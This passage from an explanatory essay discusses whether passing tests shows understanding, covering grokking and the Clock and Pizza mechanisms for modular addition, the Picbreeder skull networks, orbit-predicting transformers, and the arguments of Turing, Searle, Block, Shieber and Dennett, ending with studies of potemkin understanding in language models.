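1. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.866) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.
2. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.866 + 0 = 0.866
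3. Each possible answer, with angle C, gets the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(A + B − C). The answer 2, at 60°, scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8 scores −1.
4. The network returns the answer with the highest score, which is 2.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

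Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's output. When they removed everything except the components for the five circles, the network's error fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five increased the error greatly. The network therefore depends on the rotations, which could not have been established just by observing that its signals resemble sine waves.

### The role of weight decay

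Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the circles to follow how this affected the network:

- For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised.
- From then until pass 9,400, the rotation mechanism formed and gradually took over the training cases, while the held-out error barely changed.
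- By pass 14,000, weight decay had removed most of what the network had memorised, and the held-out error had dropped sharply.

The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. The held-out score improved suddenly, but the mechanism responsible had been developing for thousands of passes.

It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda's networks never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power's division network generalised without weight decay, after a million steps. In other experiments by Power and colleagues, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalise as those trained with most alternatives. Instabilities in training may sometimes have a similar effect to weight decay.

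The delay is not essential. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch between how training and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

### Clocks and pizzas

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two kinds of mechanism matter in modular addition, one that memorises and one that generalises. But more than one mechanism can generalise. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods that reached 100% accuracy, the rotation method, which they call the Clock, and another they call the Pizza.

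The Pizza also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. On the 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 makes 2, and the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the halfway point is at 1 o'clock, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line from 1 to 7, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the answer this way takes only averages and absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply.

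The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks get around this by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 100% with six.

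Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to help tell the methods apart. In a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When they isolated individual circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

The network's design influenced which method it learned. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs, can perform the multiplication that the Clock needs. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Nobody has explained most of the networks without circles in comparable detail.

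*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how deep these differences go, arguing that the networks carry out a single abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of implementing that algorithm. Either way, both get all 3,481 sums right, so someone who only wants correct sums has no reason to prefer one.

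### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but seem to differ in whether they contain a general rule.

The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next 15, with no set target. Each picture comes from a separate small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. The networks started small, and evolution occasionally added neurons and connections.

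Kumar and colleagues made the second by first rearranging the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in the original picture, which produced a copy that looks identical. The picture shows the network's output for the whole range of inputs, so a held-out test would have almost nothing left to check.

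Each neuron's response can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the two sides do not match until the final layer, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time through a range of values and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened the mouth and another closed an eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. They call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job for the left and right sides, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence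 II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can match on all the observed data and still differ once someone intervenes.

Kumar and colleagues judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. They also chose which examples to print, aiming to show both networks at their best while staying typical, but they published the complete set for others to check. Another objection is that the copy might contain orderly features spread over many neurons, which looking at single neurons and weights would not reveal. To test this, they looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. In these tests too, only the Picbreeder skull varied in meaningful ways.

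The cause is harder to establish, because the two networks differ in more than the optimiser. People are drawn to symmetry and may have selected for it early. The Picbreeder network also grew gradually, while the copy had its full size from the start. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient training. This fits results for logic circuits, which became modular when their goals kept changing but not when the goal stayed the same.

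*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient training can build pictures from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, which makes it easier to vary one condition at a time. It aimed to reproduce the conditions of the original experiment rather than the quality of the networks.

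The networks in all these comparisons are tiny. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) gives a butterfly as another example of the original contrast, but there too each network draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a huge number of skulls might start to compute symmetry once and reuse it.

Their evidence from large models is thin. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 all three times. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 gets both right, but by Kumar's own argument, correct answers don't show whether it has learned a single way of adding or just has separate methods that cover more cases.

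### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained network had learned a general rule by giving it a new task. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on held-out systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

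Kepler could predict orbits in the 17th century by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had found something like Newton's law, it should have been easy to adapt it to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used forces from 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all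 five samples.

Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the training data, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and positions alone might not be enough to work out the force. Only the distance then varied within a system, but the network still did not recover the law.

A similar pattern appeared in the board game Othello. Networks that had been trained only to predict moves almost always predicted legal ones. When adapted to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Training on moves still helped with some new tasks. A transformer trained this way could be adapted to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

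Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some planetary positions and a few of the forces. The models mostly failed to fill in the remaining forces. This is weak evidence about current models, because these three are more than a year old and the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

### Disputes about the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how Vafa's team encoded the network's data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to work out distances, let alone forces.

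Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how accurately a simple linear formula could read physical quantities from its internal signals (again, 1 is perfect):

| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
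| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network with only two positions has little choice but to compute something like a force. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Anyone who chose between these networks by their prediction scores would therefore have picked Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

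Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that Vafa's method damages what it is meant to measure, because further training changes the network. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the further-trained network came to rely on constants such as mass and discarded quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance. They instead kept the network fixed and trained only a linear formula to read its signals. On unfamiliar systems, the readings had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square law, compared with about 0.05 after further training.

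Further training can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulate fluids, including one that predicted a supernova badly. The linear formula could not recover the explosion's energy from that network, but the results appeared accurate after further training.

These findings are compatible with Vafa's. A linear formula can show that information about gravity is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. In Vafa's experiment, the network did not use that information when people adapted it to a new task, as they often do with such models.

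### When memorising costs more than a rule

In modular addition, a memorised table gets full marks on the training data, so the training score didn't favour learning a rule. The network learned the rule because it took less to encode. Each extra training case adds to what a memorised table must encode, while the same rotations work for any number of pairs. More data should therefore favour the rule, and Power and colleagues found that it does. For one operation, when they trained on about a quarter of the table, using 1% less data increased the time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

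A rule that is short to write down can still be hard for a network to learn. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power's networks memorised their training cases but never generalised within the training limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. Changing a network's design can change how hard the rule is to learn compared with memorising the cases. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes restricting a network so that it has little capacity to memorise, in the expectation that it will skip the memorisation phase.

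A simple rule does not necessarily apply beyond what the training task requires. For example, an ellipse predicts the rest of an orbit very well, but it does not give the force on a planet of unknown mass.

The rotation method also appears in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both the delay and the trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, which also had only one operation to learn. Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and the studies that Kumar and colleagues cite found that these models often combine many partial rules, each valid only for certain ranges of numbers. For example, Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total from the rough size of each number.

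## Whether passing a test can show understanding

Philosophers argued about whether behaviour can reveal understanding long before anyone could examine a trained network. Some think that good enough performance proves understanding, while others think that a process that understands nothing could produce the same answers.

### Judging by performance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and proposed replacing it with a game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

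Turing's test can show that a machine thinks, but failing it does not prove that the machine can't. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game.

Examiners already use a similar method in oral exams, or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagines examining a machine this way on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question depends on the last answer, so the machine can't prepare for them all, which makes the viva a held-out test.

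Turing also argued that people have no better evidence that other people think. Instead of arguing over who thinks, they follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. But people know that others have brains like their own, which they don't know about a machine.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English and a supply of Chinese writing, which Searle cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle also answers questions in English. An outsider would judge both sets of answers equally good, but Searle understands only the English. A computer running the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never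 enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the case to Jekyll and Hyde, who share a body. Hyde carries out the process and understands no Chinese, but Jekyll, the process itself, might understand it if certain other conditions were met. Searle had considered a version of this idea and held that the English-speaking part of the person knows that a story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which.

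McCarthy has found a gap in Searle's argument, because a person's ignorance does not prove that the process they carry out lacks understanding. Someone who works through a chess program by hand may have no idea why its moves are good, yet the moves can still follow a strategy. But Searle is right that the systems reply offers little evidence for understanding beyond the correct answers, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough.

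Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He argues that no program is sufficient for thinking by itself, whatever its design. His argument therefore applies equally to a program that looks up sums in a list and one that works them out.

### Block's table of conversations

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects to one kind of program instead of all of them. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

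1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could say within the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the person copying them can play chess.

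The machine is a vast version of the stored table for the majority function. Because its replies are sensible in every possible conversation, a held-out test of the same length could not expose it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. The system does not have to work like a human brain. Block would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent, and also a machine whose designers had given it its own ability to learn and solve problems. He excludes the lookup machine because it looks up replies that someone else has written.

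### Why nobody could build the table

Block anticipated the objection that the table would be impossibly large, and answered that it only needs to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. But someone testing a real machine wants to know whether that machine could be using such a table.

We can estimate the table's size from Block's figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a number he calls arbitrary. If the judge can ask any of them at each turn, the table needs a separate reply for every possible sequence of questions.

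| Questions from the judge | Replies the table must store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 14 | 10²¹⁰ |

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares the size of the table with the storage capacity of the universe. If the smallest region that can hold one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, a cubic metre holds 10¹⁰⁵ bits, and the accessible universe, at no more than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, holds at most 10¹⁸⁴. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, although more recent physics suggests a limit of about 10¹²⁰. The table reaches 10¹²⁰ replies at the eighth question and passes 10²⁰⁰ at the fourteenth. Even with 1,000 possible questions at each turn, it would reach 10¹²⁰ replies after 40 questions.

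Shieber bases his calculation on the estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. At that rate, a conversation of about 670 characters, which takes less than a minute to speak, is already too long for any table that could fit in the universe.

A few conversations prove nothing, since a small lookup table could contain replies for just those. Shieber therefore has the judge choose conversations at random. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than 75% of k random ones is at most e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Like the Occam bound for logic circuits, this bound uses random tests to draw a conclusion about untested cases.

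Arithmetic is a more practical example. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 20 digits. Storing one of their sums takes about 70 bits, so a machine with a terabyte of memory (8 × 10¹² bits) can hold roughly 10¹¹ of them. The chance that a randomly chosen sum is stored is about 1 in 10²⁹, and a guess would have little better than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. If the machine gets even one randomly chosen sum right, it has almost certainly compressed the task into a method of calculation far shorter than a list of the answers.

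Passing a test can show understanding only if the questions are unpredictable. Shieber warns about demonstrations in which the judge keeps to topics the machine can handle, because the transcript looks just as impressive to anyone else who reads it. A published benchmark has a similar weakness if its questions are in a model's training data.

Shieber claims to have defeated only Block's argument and accepts that another argument against Turing's test might succeed. Block had pointed out that adding a size limit to the definition of intelligence concedes his main point, since the limit concerns what is inside the machine. The two positions are compatible because Block's table refutes the definition but doesn't realistically explain how any actual machine passes a long, unpredictable test.

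### What compression leaves open

A system can have a compact method without understanding. A pocket calculator adds with a very compact method, and Searle gives an adding machine as an obvious example of something that understands nothing. The network that adds by rotating around circles also has a compact method, but nothing in it connects the numbers to things someone might count.

Some compact methods are only tricks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block describes it as 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A suspicious user could expose it quickly. Other compact methods are accurate but limited, such as the ellipses that predict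 orbits without identifying the force that causes them.

Block also describes a machine that would be much harder to expose. It calculates the path of every particle in a person's body to produce exactly the replies that person would give. It needs no table of conversations and could keep going for years. Block argues that when the person does philosophy, the machine only computes trajectories. This argument is less convincing than the one against the table, because the simulation reproduces every step of the person's reasoning instead of storing the results. According to Shieber, Block has since said that a similar claim about simulating a person's psychology goes too far.

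### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks skill need not come from understanding. He calls this "competence without comprehension" and credits the idea to Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces well-designed organisms although nothing in the process understands why the designs work, and a computer can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

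In a 2017 review of Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* for The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel explains that people, too, digest meals and turn sound waves into sentences without knowing how or why their bodies do it this way. Dennett calls the reasons behind such abilities "free-floating" because they explain why the abilities survived, although nobody had those reasons in mind. The unconnected cells in Thompson's tone discriminator are an engineering example, because nobody knew their function until Thompson and Layzell worked it out.

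Dennett thinks comprehension exists but is built from "uncomprehending competences compounded over time". He told Big Think that it is an effect of many competences, not a separate source of them. On this view, no single test could establish understanding, but success on tests of a wide range of skills would be good evidence.

In *Competence without comprehension*, another review of the book, Papineau objects that Dennett attributes too little of modern culture to deliberate design. According to Papineau, most social scientists accept that advanced culture depends on people understanding how their actions will achieve their goals. Philosophy Talk reports that he also thinks Dennett does not distinguish clearly enough between human and animal comprehension. Nagel finds much of Dennett's account of competence illuminating but rejects his separate claim that consciousness is an illusion.

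Papineau's first objection concerns what comprehension does, not where it comes from. For instance, Thompson and Layzell understood part of their circuit, which let them predict its long-term reliability. Dennett can reply that making such predictions is a competence. If so, a test of understanding should include it, for example with questions about what would happen if part of the problem changed.

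### Exams made for people

Dennett accepts that seeking comprehension is almost always the right way for people to become competent (2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in the blog post *competence without comprehension*, 2012). This helps explain why a short exam can reveal so much about a student but may reveal less about a machine.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. It treats a person's grasp of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and calls the correct function f*. People get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

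A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that only people with the correct function f* answer correctly. A machine has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but its own f differs from f* on other questions. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.)

The majority function of three bits is a small example. If a learner can only produce functions that treat the three inputs alike, the questions 000, 001, 110 and 111 are a keystone set, because majority is the only one of these functions that gets all four right. If the learner can make any mistake, 16 functions pass the same four questions.

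The same exam result can therefore mean different things for different candidates. Suppose 50 out of 100 students understand a concept and can all define it, while only 2 of the other 50 can recite the definition. A student who gives the right definition then has a 96% chance of understanding the concept (50 out of 52). Now suppose the candidates are machines, and 40 of the 50 that don't understand the concept can recite the definition. The chance falls to 56% (50 out of 90). The Fields medallists made a similar point about using famous problems to test new ideas.

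As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But that score may not show that the model can do the other things people expect of a person with the same score.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers then tested whether it could recognise examples of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

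The models got about 27% of the recognition questions wrong, and 40% each of the production and editing tasks. (The published figure for recognition is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate at producing examples, 23%, and Qwen2-VL had the highest, 62%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly classified those lines as not rhyming.

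In another experiment, the models produced examples or non-examples of a concept and then judged them in a separate conversation. On average, a model's judgement contradicted its earlier answer about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two models trained to reason before answering.

The third experiment was automated. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded answers to them, including some that were deliberately wrong. Its grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also fail to notice its mistakes. But slips and ambiguous questions can also cause disagreements,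 so the result is more safely described as a measure of errors.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. They give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can define a psychological bias and still fail to spot it in a story. Some of the recognition questions required models to spot biases in Reddit posts that experts had labelled.

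A related objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required a model to answer several recognition questions correctly before it passed, and report that later performance was only modestly better under this stricter requirement. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so this standard makes good but imperfect performance look poor.

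### Later tests

That study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates are not estimates for the leading models of late 2026. Later studies have found other gaps between exam scores and what models can do. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contrasts high scores in programming contests and science exams with failures on tasks as simple as counting the letters in a word. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on familiar logic puzzles with small changes. The models often gave reasoning that fitted the original puzzle instead of the changed one. A person who had memorised the original answer might do the same, so a good examiner would change the puzzle to check for memorisation.

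*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot errors that researchers had introduced into definitions. There were 69 false definitions that every model missed. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. These counts show that the failures happen, but they are not error rates.

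One false definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure has to be in the primary component. The study suggests that the reasoning models knew enough to fill in the missing words without noticing that they were missing. An experienced engineer reading quickly might do the same, so this mistake could reflect knowledge of the subject rather than a lack of it. It is harder to excuse a model that identified the problem in its written reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway. To tell the two kinds of mistake apart, an examiner could follow up, as in Turing's viva, by asking which failures the definition covers as written.
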